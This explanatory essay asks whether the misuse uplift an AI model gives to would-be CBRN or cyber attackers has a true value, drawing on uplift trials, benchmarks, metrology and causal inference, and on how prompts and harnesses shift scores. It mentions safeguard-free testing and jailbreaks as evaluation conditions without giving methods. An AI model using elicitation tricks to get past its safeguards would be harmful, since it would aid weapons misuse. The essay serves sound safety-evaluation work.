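# Does the uplift an AI model gives to misusers have a true value?

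## What is misuse uplift and how is it measured?

Misuse uplift is how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model increases a person's ability to do harm. Research focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on cyberattacks. The models studied are mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model can therefore explain a dangerous procedure well and still give little uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same explanation. Early sceptics about AI and bioweapons made the same comparison, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and doubted that a chatbot could provide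 any knowledge that web search did not already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told the outlet that getting a synthesized answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for changes between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, because some uplift studies find no improvement. Uplift can be defined neutrally as the difference, whether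 positive, zero or negative, that access to an AI model makes to a person's success at a task, measured against a stated comparison.

### A harmless example and three scales

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners build a small weather station from a kit in one afternoon. She recruits 200 people who have never built one and gives them all the kit and web search. She also gives the chatbot to 100 of them, chosen at random. By evening, 30 people with the chatbot have a working station, compared with 10 people without it. The success rate with the model, p1, is 0.30, and the rate without it, p0, is 0.10.

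Ideally the teacher would see how the same person does on the same afternoon both with and without the chatbot. That is impossible because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so she compares two groups instead. Assigning people by lot makes the groups alike on average, so the success rate of the group without the chatbot estimates how the other group would have done without it. Statisticians call this the potential outcomes framework. It requires a treatment that stays the same and a clear account of what would have happened otherwise. Paskov and colleagues argue that language models make both requirements hard to meet.

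From the same two rates she can compute three different figures.

The absolute difference is p1 − p0 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Out of every hundred beginners who try, twenty more succeed.

The risk ratio is p1/p0 = 0.30/0.10 = 3. Beginners with the chatbot succeed three times as often. ("Risk" is a medical inheritance and means only the probability of the outcome.)

The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of success are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, with the chatbot and 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, without it, so the odds ratio is about 3.86. People often read this as "3.86 times as likely", which is wrong unless success is rare in both groups.

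The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. In the table below, the teacher's result stands above two other invented results.

| Rate with model (p1) | Rate without (p0) | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 3.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5.00 | 5.21 |

A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is the largest uplift of the three as a ratio and the smallest as a difference. To estimate how many more attempts will succeed, one needs the difference and a guess at the number of attempts. The ratio describes how much easier the task has become relative to where people started, and it can look dramatic even when hardly anyone succeeds.

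Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone as the main measure, because this ratio has no units and so can be compared across tasks. The ratio breaks down when nobody succeeds without the model, since the denominator is then zero and the ratio goes to infinity. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small study cannot establish that it is. Even if one in ten beginners would succeed unaided, a group of ten will produce no successes about 35 per cent of the time.

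Many studies also record something other than success or failure, such as minutes of work or marks out of ten. A ratio of times is easy to interpret, but a ratio of marks is meaningful only if zero means "nothing achieved" and each additional mark represents the same amount of achievement, which is seldom certain when a panel gives the ratings.

### Benchmarks, graded plans and trials

Evaluators have three main instruments for measuring uplift, and each involves people to a different degree.

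A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators test the model on its own and record the share of questions it answers correctly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the most common type of biological-risk evaluation in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Benchmarks are quick and easy to repeat, but Epoch AI reports that models soon reach the top scores and that the implications for real risk remain uncertain.

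The score gives neither p1 nor p0, because no person attempts a task. To infer uplift from the score, an evaluator has to assume that missing knowledge is what holds the person back, that the person would ask suitable questions and notice wrong answers, and that the same knowledge was not already easy to find elsewhere. Comparing the model with human experts still requires these assumptions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares a model's knowledge with that of experts, but holds that its usefulness should be compared with that of the most accessible alternative, the internet.

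In expert grading of plans, participants write a plan for a harmful project, some with a model and some without, and specialists mark the plans, which nobody carries out. In Anthropic's version, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that the groups had 8 to 10 members, that the model-assisted group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and that the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six developers it surveyed, though OpenAI had run one on its older GPT-4 model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes that trial, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students were randomly assigned to do written tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

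In a much larger study from Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans from 527 non-experts across the four CBRN domains. One group planned with internet search only, another planned from the start with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and a third planned with internet search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design separates the help a model gives in drafting a plan from the help it gives in improving one. Graders who did not know whether the writer had used the model judged each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated its probability of success. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings.

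The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if a difference was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the marking scale, in both drafting and revising. Only the radiological domain met this test. Failing such a strict test does not establish that uplift was zero in the other domains, but the study does show that the quality of model-assisted work can be a poor guide to uplift. An evaluator who looked only at quality would have rated the chemical and radiological domains about the same, because graders judged 69 per cent of the model-assisted chemical work and 68 per cent of the radiological work to be expert-level or better.

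Treating graded plans as evidence of uplift assumes that plans with higher marks are more likely to succeed in the real world. Gupta and colleagues concede that their graders' estimates are projections that were not checked against any executed plan, and they regard this as unavoidable because no one may test such plans for real. Graders may also be swayed by fluency, since a model can make a plan longer and smoother without making it more workable. Hiding the group labels doesn't remove this problem, because graders still read the prose.

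In a randomized trial of the task itself, participants attempt the task and researchers count who succeeds, with access to the model assigned at random, as in the weather-station example. OpenAI also assigned its participants at random, but the outcome it measured was a written answer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Its organisers call it the largest and longest in-person trial of AI in biology. Such trials come closest to observing p1 and p0 directly, but they take a lot of time and money. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them, in biology, software, medicine and other fields. Fifteen of the studies were randomized trials, and seven bore on worst-case misuse. They had between under 20 and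 nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

A trial can accurately measure a model's effect on the task it tests and still leave the effect on the harmful task uncertain. Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safe task that requires similar skills. They must assume that help with the proxy predicts help with the harmful task, and that the volunteers resemble the people who might misuse a model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing the first assumption by checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. Their example standard requires the predictions to explain more than a quarter of the variation. A proxy that met this standard could still leave most of the variation unexplained, and no one would have checked its predictions against the harmful task itself.

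Researchers must also decide what to measure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend taking several measurements at key points of a procedure, chosen based on an explicit account of the threat, rather than relying on a single measure of success or failure after a fixed time. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model does the task by itself. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether a person worked productively with the model or just passed on its answer.

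### The conditions behind a figure

All three instruments depend on choices about how to run the model, and the field has its own vocabulary for them.

Elicitation is what testers do to get a model's best performance, such as prompting it, giving it tools, allowing repeated attempts and training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the performance it would reach with more or better elicitation. Testers can't determine this gap from the test result, because they haven't yet seen the better performance. A poor score may therefore reflect a weak model or poor elicitation.

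The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. People can use the same model through a plain chat window or in a harness that lets it search, run programs and check its own work. The budget is the limit on money, time, attempts or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), in a test or for an imagined misuser.

Safeguards keep a model from helping with harm, and include training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers who remove the safeguards, as Anthropic did, estimate what the model could contribute if someone got past them. Testing with safeguards in place comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user would get.

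The comparison group is the people without the model, or the resources they have, and it determines p0. In misuse studies it usually means people with internet access, but it can also be people with a different model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made such a comparison in a harmless pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6, and a comparison with people who had no AI at all could have given quite a different number.

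The conditions of an uplift figure are everything that must be fixed before the figure means something: the model version, safeguards, elicitation, user, task, scoring and comparison group. Scoring is included because it can change the conclusions drawn from a trial. When Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues rescored one step of the Active Site trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the apparent reasons for the participants' failures changed.

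### Why the figure matters, and the difficulty with it

Developers and lawmakers attach duties to the results of such evaluations. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have made voluntary commitments that apply at stated levels of risk. Several of those commitments describe something close to uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy CBRN weapons. A threshold is the level of capability or uplift at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. When it is defined with words like "meaningful"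 and "significantly", evaluators have to decide what number would meet it.

Gupta and colleagues set their bar at a tenth of the marking scale, which is ten percentage points where graders estimate a probability. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Among the invented results in the table, a rise from 10 to 30 per cent would meet only the ten-point threshold, and a rise from 1 to 5 per cent would meet only the fivefold one. The two teams also disagree about the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many of them. Gupta and colleagues applied it, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can hide real risks.

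Even if evaluators agreed on a scale and a threshold, they would still have to choose the test conditions. Amazon's team tested one model and found material uplift in one of four domains, the radiological one. In at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects on both drafting and revising, but in opposite directions. After further training and changes to the content filter, the model no longer crossed the team's thresholds in any domain. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks, ways of working or safeguards. The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

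However, decisions about whether to release a model, and with what protections, usually concern the model as a whole. The same model can yield different uplift figures depending on the user, the harness, the budget and the comparison group, and each figure is correct for the conditions that produced it. It is not obvious which of those figures, if any, is the model's uplift.

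## What would give uplift a true value?

If each uplift figure belongs to the conditions that produced it, uplift is a function in the mathematical sense: conditions go in and a number comes out. On the scale of absolute differences, the function is

U(v, s, e, u, t, c) = p1(v, s, e, u, t) − p0(u, t, c)

where v is the model version, s its safeguards, e the elicitation (including the harness and the budget), u the user, t the task and its scoring, and c the comparison group. As before, p1 and p0 are the success rates with and without the model. The version, the safeguards and the elicitation enter only through p1, and the comparison group only through p0. If people without the model get a better alternative, the model's uplift can fall although nobody has changed the model.

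If each of the six arguments has two settings, U has 2⁶ = 64 values, and a trial with two groups estimates one of them. "The" uplift of a model could mean the value at one agreed combination of settings, an average over many combinations, the highest value U can reach, or a property the model has whatever the settings. Metrologists, psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on each of these ideas for other quantities.

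### A steel bar and a sheet of metal

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, is the standard guide to stating measurement uncertainty. It starts from the target quantity, or measurand, which is the quantity a study intends to measure. The definition must be detailed enough to give the quantity a single value for practical purposes, and how much detail that takes depends on the accuracy required.

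JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Steel expands by roughly 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so the bar is about 60 micrometres longer at 25 °C than at 20 °C. An engineer who needs the length to the nearest millimetre can ignore the difference. At micrometre accuracy, "the length of the bar" has no single value until she specifies a temperature, and JCGM calls for the air pressure too. By international convention, engineers state lengths at 20 °C.

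If her workshop is at 25 °C, she doesn't have to cool it. She measures the bar and the temperature, and calculates

L20 = L25 / (1 + 5α)

where α is the expansion coefficient of the steel. The correction has an uncertainty of its own. If she knows α only to within one millionth per degree, the corrected length could be out by 5 micrometres, and she can state that too.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, or VIM, defines a true value as a value consistent with the definition of a quantity, which allows for more than one. Another VIM definition, reproduced in a glossary from the laboratory accreditor IAS (2022), refers to "the set of true quantity values" of a measurand. JCGM's guide avoids the word "true" because the true value of a quantity is simply its value, and it describes a unique true value as an idealized concept. Metrologists are still revising these terms, and a committee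 draft of the VIM's fourth edition from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, changes how the VIM treats true value, error and uncertainty.

A second example in JCGM's guide shows how one quantity can have several true values. Someone uses a micrometer to measure the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. The sheet is slightly thicker at another place, and both values fit the definition, which gave a temperature but no place. However good the micrometer is, the only way to reduce the spread between places is to define the quantity more fully, for instance by naming the spot. This spread is the definitional uncertainty, which has a separate entry from measurement uncertainty in JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*.

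"The uplift this model gives to novices" is more like the thickness of the sheet than the length of the bar at 20 °C, because it varies with the novice and the way they prompt the model, just as thickness varies with where the micrometer is placed. A larger trial gives a more precise estimate of the average over its own participants, but it doesn't determine which people and prompts the phrase covers. JCGM warns that a poor definition can lead laboratories to different results for what appears to be the same quantity. A definition may also omit a parameter because someone wrongly assumed that its effect was negligible, as when an uplift study names the model but omits its content filter settings.

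### Expected scores and averages over conditions

Psychologists had to deal with the fact that a pupil who takes the same test twice rarely gets the same mark. *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968) defines a person's true score on a test as the expected value of the observed score, meaning the average over endless repetitions of the same test with the same person under the same conditions. The error is the observed score minus the true score, so its average is zero by definition. This doesn't show that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a pupil who barely reads English has a true score on a mathematics test set in English, but that score may be a poor measure of his mathematical ability.

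People learn from taking a test, so nobody can repeat it on the same person under the same conditions. Lord and Novick borrow a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which an interviewer asks a man the same question repeatedly and erases his memory after each answer. With a language model, this is close to ordinary practice. An evaluator who has a snapshot, a fixed and identified version of the model with its settings, can restart it with an empty memory and ask the same question a thousand times. The true score of a model working alone is therefore easy to estimate. Measuring uplift also requires people, whose memories nobody can erase, so a trial estimates expected success rates for groups.

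Under fixed conditions, an expected success rate always exists, because any repeatable procedure that ends in success or failure has some probability of success. The difficulty is that there are many such rates, since even rewording the prompt gives the model another true score.

*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach et al., 1972) addresses this with the universe score, which is a person's average over all the conditions the tester would accept. A school that tests writing, for example, seldom cares about one particular essay question, morning or marker, and would have accepted others. The universe score for uplift is the average of U over a set of admissible settings.

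Suppose the teacher with the weather stations could have given her beginners any of four tip sheets on using the chatbot, and the uplift would have been 5, 15, 25 or 35 percentage points depending on the sheet. With equal weights, the universe score is 20 points. If she excludes the two best sheets as unrealistic coaching, the score falls to 10, and if she excludes the two worst as incompetent, it rises to 30, even though the chatbot and the beginners are the same. Four sheets with uplifts of 18, 19, 21 and 22 points would also average 20, but the choice between them would hardly matter. Cronbach and colleagues developed methods for estimating how much each source of variation contributes to the spread.

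An average also needs weights. An examiner can take them from a syllabus, which lists the topics and how much each counts. No such list exists for the ways people might prompt a model or the software they might build around it. "The average over all prompts" has no value until someone decides which prompts to include and how much weight to give each.

### When access comes in several versions

Statisticians who study cause and effect often take the weights from what happened to the people in a study. They began by worrying about vaguely defined treatments. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) argued that studies of obesity and mortality do not state which interventions on body weight they compare. A person can reach the same weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and the effect on survival will differ, so "the effect of weighing less" has no single value for that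 person.

The missing condition is called the no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) notes that studies in the potential outcomes framework generally make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. If versions of the treatment work differently, a person has several possible outcomes with the treatment, so there is no single difference from the outcome without it.

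Access to a model has many versions. Suppose half of the teacher's chatbot group used a plain chat window and succeeded 15 per cent of the time, while the other half could also send photographs of their wiring and succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The success rate for the whole group is an average weighted by the share that received each version:

p1 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30

With p0 at 0.10, the uplift is 5 percentage points for the plain window, 35 for the window with photographs, and 20 overall. The overall figure is correct for giving access in that mixture, but not for either window alone. If nine users in ten had the photograph feature a year later, and nothing else had changed, p1 would be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.42 and the uplift would be 32 points.

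The teacher can do this calculation only if she recorded who had which version and assigned the versions at random. If the beginners chose for themselves, the handier ones might have preferred to send photographs, and their skill would then account for some of the 45 per cent. The 20-point figure would still be valid, because the chatbot itself was still assigned at random, but she could no longer recalculate it for another mixture of versions. VanderWeele and Hernán also discuss effects for a distribution of versions that researchers specify in advance, and describe settings in which ignoring the versions does no harm, the simplest being when every version works equally well.

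Going without the treatment can also have several versions, though in medicine it often has only one. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* deals with liver transplants, which have many versions because donor livers differ in quality, while going without a transplant has only one. Going without a particular AI model can mean using a textbook, a search engine, a search engine that writes its own answers, or a rival model. Paskov and colleagues note that the spread of AI tools into everyday work makes it harder to specify a control group and to keep the treatment out of it. When both groups have several versions, p1 and p0 are both weighted averages, and U can change because the mix of versions in either group changes.

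In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), Judea Pearl rejected Hernán and Taubman's conclusion. He argued that causal relations hold whether or not anyone has stated how to manipulate the cause. He has a point about the weather stations. The chatbot helps beginners in both versions, so we can say that it helps without knowing the mixture, although whether it helps by 20 points depends on the mixture. A cause can therefore be real even if the size of its effect is indefinite, and an evaluator might base a decision on the effect's direction or a lower limit on its size. But even the direction can depend on the conditions, as it did between drafting and revising in Amazon's study.

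### A capability that the model has in itself

Philosophers have looked for something more stable than performance. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a dark room he makes mistakes, but he hasn't lost the ability. Linguists and psychologists call the ability competence and the visible result performance. Kevin might succeed without the ability if he had memorised the labels of the vases he was shown.

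Their definition covers both cases. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" (their quotation marks). A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They suggest testing whether the output changes with details that matter to the task and stays the same when other details change. For example, a model that is really adding 23 and 34 gives a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

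This view has three consequences for misuse. First, refusals are weak evidence about capability, because a model that declines a request is not trying to fulfil it. Harding and Sharadin count jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, among the changes that alter performance but not capability. Second, reliable success in one harness establishes the capability, but failure in ten does not rule it out, because the model might succeed in another. Third, what counts as part of the model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and trained parameters, and treat prompts, filters and tools as background conditions, but they allow that very elaborate software around a model may amount to a new model. Whether a content filter belongs under v or s in the function U is also partly a matter of convention.

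Some machine-learning researchers define capability differently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as reliably capable of a task when its probability of success exceeds a stated bound within a computing budget. The definitions can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might succeed 90 per cent of the time with one prompt and 10 per cent of the time with each of nineteen others. It probably has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, since one set of conditions is enough. But its average success rate over all twenty prompts is 14 per cent, so an evaluator who groups the prompts together would see a weakness.

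The budget in the second definition matters because, with no limit on attempts, "the most that a model could contribute" would be the same for the best model in existence as for a program that prints random text. Harding and Sharadin imagine such a program, which ignores its input. Given unlimited attempts and someone to recognise a correct answer, it would eventually solve any problem that has a written solution.

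Capability in this sense depends less on circumstances than U does, because one favourable set of conditions is enough to establish it. That stability doesn't carry over to uplift. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself, and they leave such claims about users to another paper. A capability also doesn't guarantee uplift. If a free rival model appears that can do the same things, the first model keeps its capabilities, but its uplift over what people already have may drop to zero.

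Part of their account carries over to uplift. For a deployed product, they would hold fixed whatever the developer controls and vary only what users can change, which in a web application is usually the prompt. An evaluator could define uplift the same way, fixing the version and safeguards as shipped and limiting elicitation to what a stated kind of user could manage on a stated budget. The evaluator would still need to specify the user, the task and the comparison group separately.

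### Does dependence on conditions prove anything?

A defender of a single uplift figure can reply that every measured quantity depends on conditions. The length of a steel bar changes with temperature, and the speed of sound depends on the temperature, pressure and composition of the air, but people still accept that both have true values.

The reply is correct, and variation alone does not show that uplift has no true value. When a phenomenon depends on a parameter such as time, or appears only as a distribution of values, JCGM's rule is to make the target the set of quantities that describe the dependence or the distribution. By this rule, the whole function U is a legitimate target, and each point on it can have a value.

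However, an engineer can use the bar's length at one temperature to calculate its length at another. This works partly because temperature is a number, so 23 °C lies between 20 °C and 25 °C, and the law of expansion is simple over that range. Other experimenters have also measured the expansion coefficient α on other pieces of the same steel, and their result applies to this one. The effect of temperature doesn't depend on who measures the bar.

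Uplift mostly lacks these advantages. Users and prompts don't lie along a scale, and no table lists how many percentage points a better harness adds. Such a table might be impossible to make, because the effect of one condition can depend on another. If a harness adds 25 points for programmers and 2 for people who can't install it, each kind of user needs a separate result. The budget is the most promising exception, since it is a number and performance may rise with it in a regular way.

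Two corrections do exist. One is the reweighting in the chatbot example, which works when a trial has estimated the effect of each version and those effects hold in the new setting. The other concerns the comparison group and is exact. Suppose 45 per cent of beginners succeed with a new model, 30 per cent with an old one and 10 per cent with web search. Then

(0.45 − 0.30) + (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

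so an evaluator who knows the new model's uplift over the old one, and the old one's uplift over web search, can add them to get the new model's uplift over web search. Risk ratios multiply in the same way: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The sum holds only if both figures refer to the same users, task and scoring, and to the same way of using the old model. It breaks down when one team tested students and the other tested professionals.

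Some useful quantities have no general law of correction either. To measure the hardness of a metal, a technician presses a standard point into it with a standard force and measures the dent. Another point or force gives a different scale, and conversions between scales are approximate. Engineers can still use the numbers because they have agreed on the procedures and quote the scale with each number. Evaluators could likewise treat uplift as the result of a named procedure with a fixed task, user group and harness. Laboratories that followed the procedure could then compare their figures. A figure wouldn't by itself predict how much the model would help a misuser who didn't follow the procedure, just as a hardness number doesn't by itself predict how long a drill bit will last.

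### Three requirements

These accounts suggest that "the uplift of this model" refers to a true value only if three separate conditions are met. The definition of uplift must be complete enough, a value must exist under that definition, and the spread of values across the details it leaves open must be either small enough for the purpose or correctable.

A definition is complete enough when two competent teams, working from the text alone, would agree on whether a set-up falls under it. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance to novices" isn't complete enough, because one team might count biology students as novices while the other might exclude anyone who has worked in a laboratory. The definition needn't mention everything, which JCGM points out would take an infinite amount of information. It can leave the wording of prompts open if it makes clear that any wording is allowed.

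A clear definition can still fail to pick out a value. A risk ratio has no value when its denominator is zero, and an average over prompts has none unless the weights are specified. For a single fixed set-up scored as success or failure, uplift does have a value on the difference scale, because both expected success rates exist whether or not anyone has measured them. The value is harder to define when the set-up changes during a study. Paskov and colleagues describe a treatment as ill-defined if the model is updated partway through. The trial will still produce a figure, but it describes a mixture of models that nobody specified.

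The remaining requirement is that the details the definition leaves open don't change U too much for the figure's intended use. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest values of U among the set-ups that the definition allows. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if uplift exceeds 10 percentage points. If U runs from 12 to 25 points over all the permitted prompts, the definition is good enough for that decision, because every permitted value is above the threshold. If U runs from 5 to 25, the decision depends on which permitted prompt is used, and recruiting more participants won't settle that. For someone who wants to predict the number of additional successful attempts, even the range from 12 to 25 is wide, because the highest prediction would be about twice the lowest.

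A loose definition is good enough when U barely varies across the conditions it leaves open. A spelling checker gives practically no help to beginners building a weather station, whoever they are and whatever they type, so its uplift is close to zero even if nothing else is specified. When U does vary, an evaluator can remove almost all of the variation by fixing the snapshot, the filter settings, the harness, the prompts, the budget, the participants, the task, the scoring and the comparison group. U then has a single value for practical purposes, but that value applies to only one configuration and doesn't cover a misuser who writes a different prompt.

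## How much does a model's score change with prompts, tools and effort?

Elicitation is the easiest of U's six arguments to vary in an experiment. An evaluator can keep the same model and tasks, change one setting and rerun the test. Most studies that do this test the model alone, so they don't measure p1. Still, if a new setting lets a model solve a task it used to fail, p1 may rise for anyone who can use that setting.

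### Prompt wording

Early work suggested that trivial changes to a prompt could change a score greatly. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage" or whether the label was capitalized. They tried ten equivalent formats for each of 53 tasks and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, but the largest, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

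Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Researchers had often compared the probabilities a model gave to a fixed list of options, as Sclar and colleagues mainly did, or searched the output for an exact pattern. Either method can miss a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

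People who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge. Their marks also show a sensitivity to the template that the averages don't show. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73 per cent of the questions, but on only 52 per cent of the hardest science questions. On the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others.

The judge is itself a language model with a prompt. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies from two different judges, which is reassuring. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether six features of a judge prompt, such as its length or the role it gives the judge, explained how well different judge models agreed with one another. Across 50 prompts, none of the features explained more than chance would. An evaluator who wants a dependable judge therefore has to test the prompt rather than rely on rules of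 style.

Other work from 2026 also finds that rewording a question can change individual answers while average scores stay steady. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions, the newest of them from the GPT-4.1 generation. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by 2.3 points, but its result on 22 per cent of the questions changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted. In *FormInv* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 got 86 per cent of answers right, but its answers to half the theorems were inconsistent across equivalent restatements. *PersistBench* (2026) found, in a check on only 50 samples, that rewording changed recent models' failure rates by 0 to 8 points.

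*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure. It tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem and found an average gap of 74.7 points between best-case and worst-case accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, solved 93.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, 99.2 per cent in at least one wording and 38.2 per cent in every wording.

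The worst case takes the least favourable wording separately for each problem, so the gap does not mean that a different prompt would cut Phi-4's score to 38 per cent. Adding more rewordings can only widen the gap. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of solving any problem in any wording, independently each time. It would average 95 per cent whichever wording the tester chose, but it would solve only 0.95²¹, or 34 per cent, of problems in all 21 wordings.

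Wording therefore affects a benchmark average less than the results from 2023 suggested. It matters more to someone who needs the answer to one particular question, because if the first wording fails, another may work. These studies kept the content of each question the same and were not designed to measure the effect of adding background, advice or a worked example, which could be larger.

### Harness

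Changes to the harness can have much larger effects. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark measures how efficiently a model learns and solves the games compared with people, and does not test misuse.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories (compaction). The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

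| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 35.9 points. Across the effort settings in the table, scores span 45 points in the Standard harness and about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so reasoning effort has no single effect on GPT-6 Astra's score, even on this one benchmark. The higher-scoring run at maximum effort also cost less, at about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

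*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already explained how a harness could affect scores so much. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

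Mixing harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's score of 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent.

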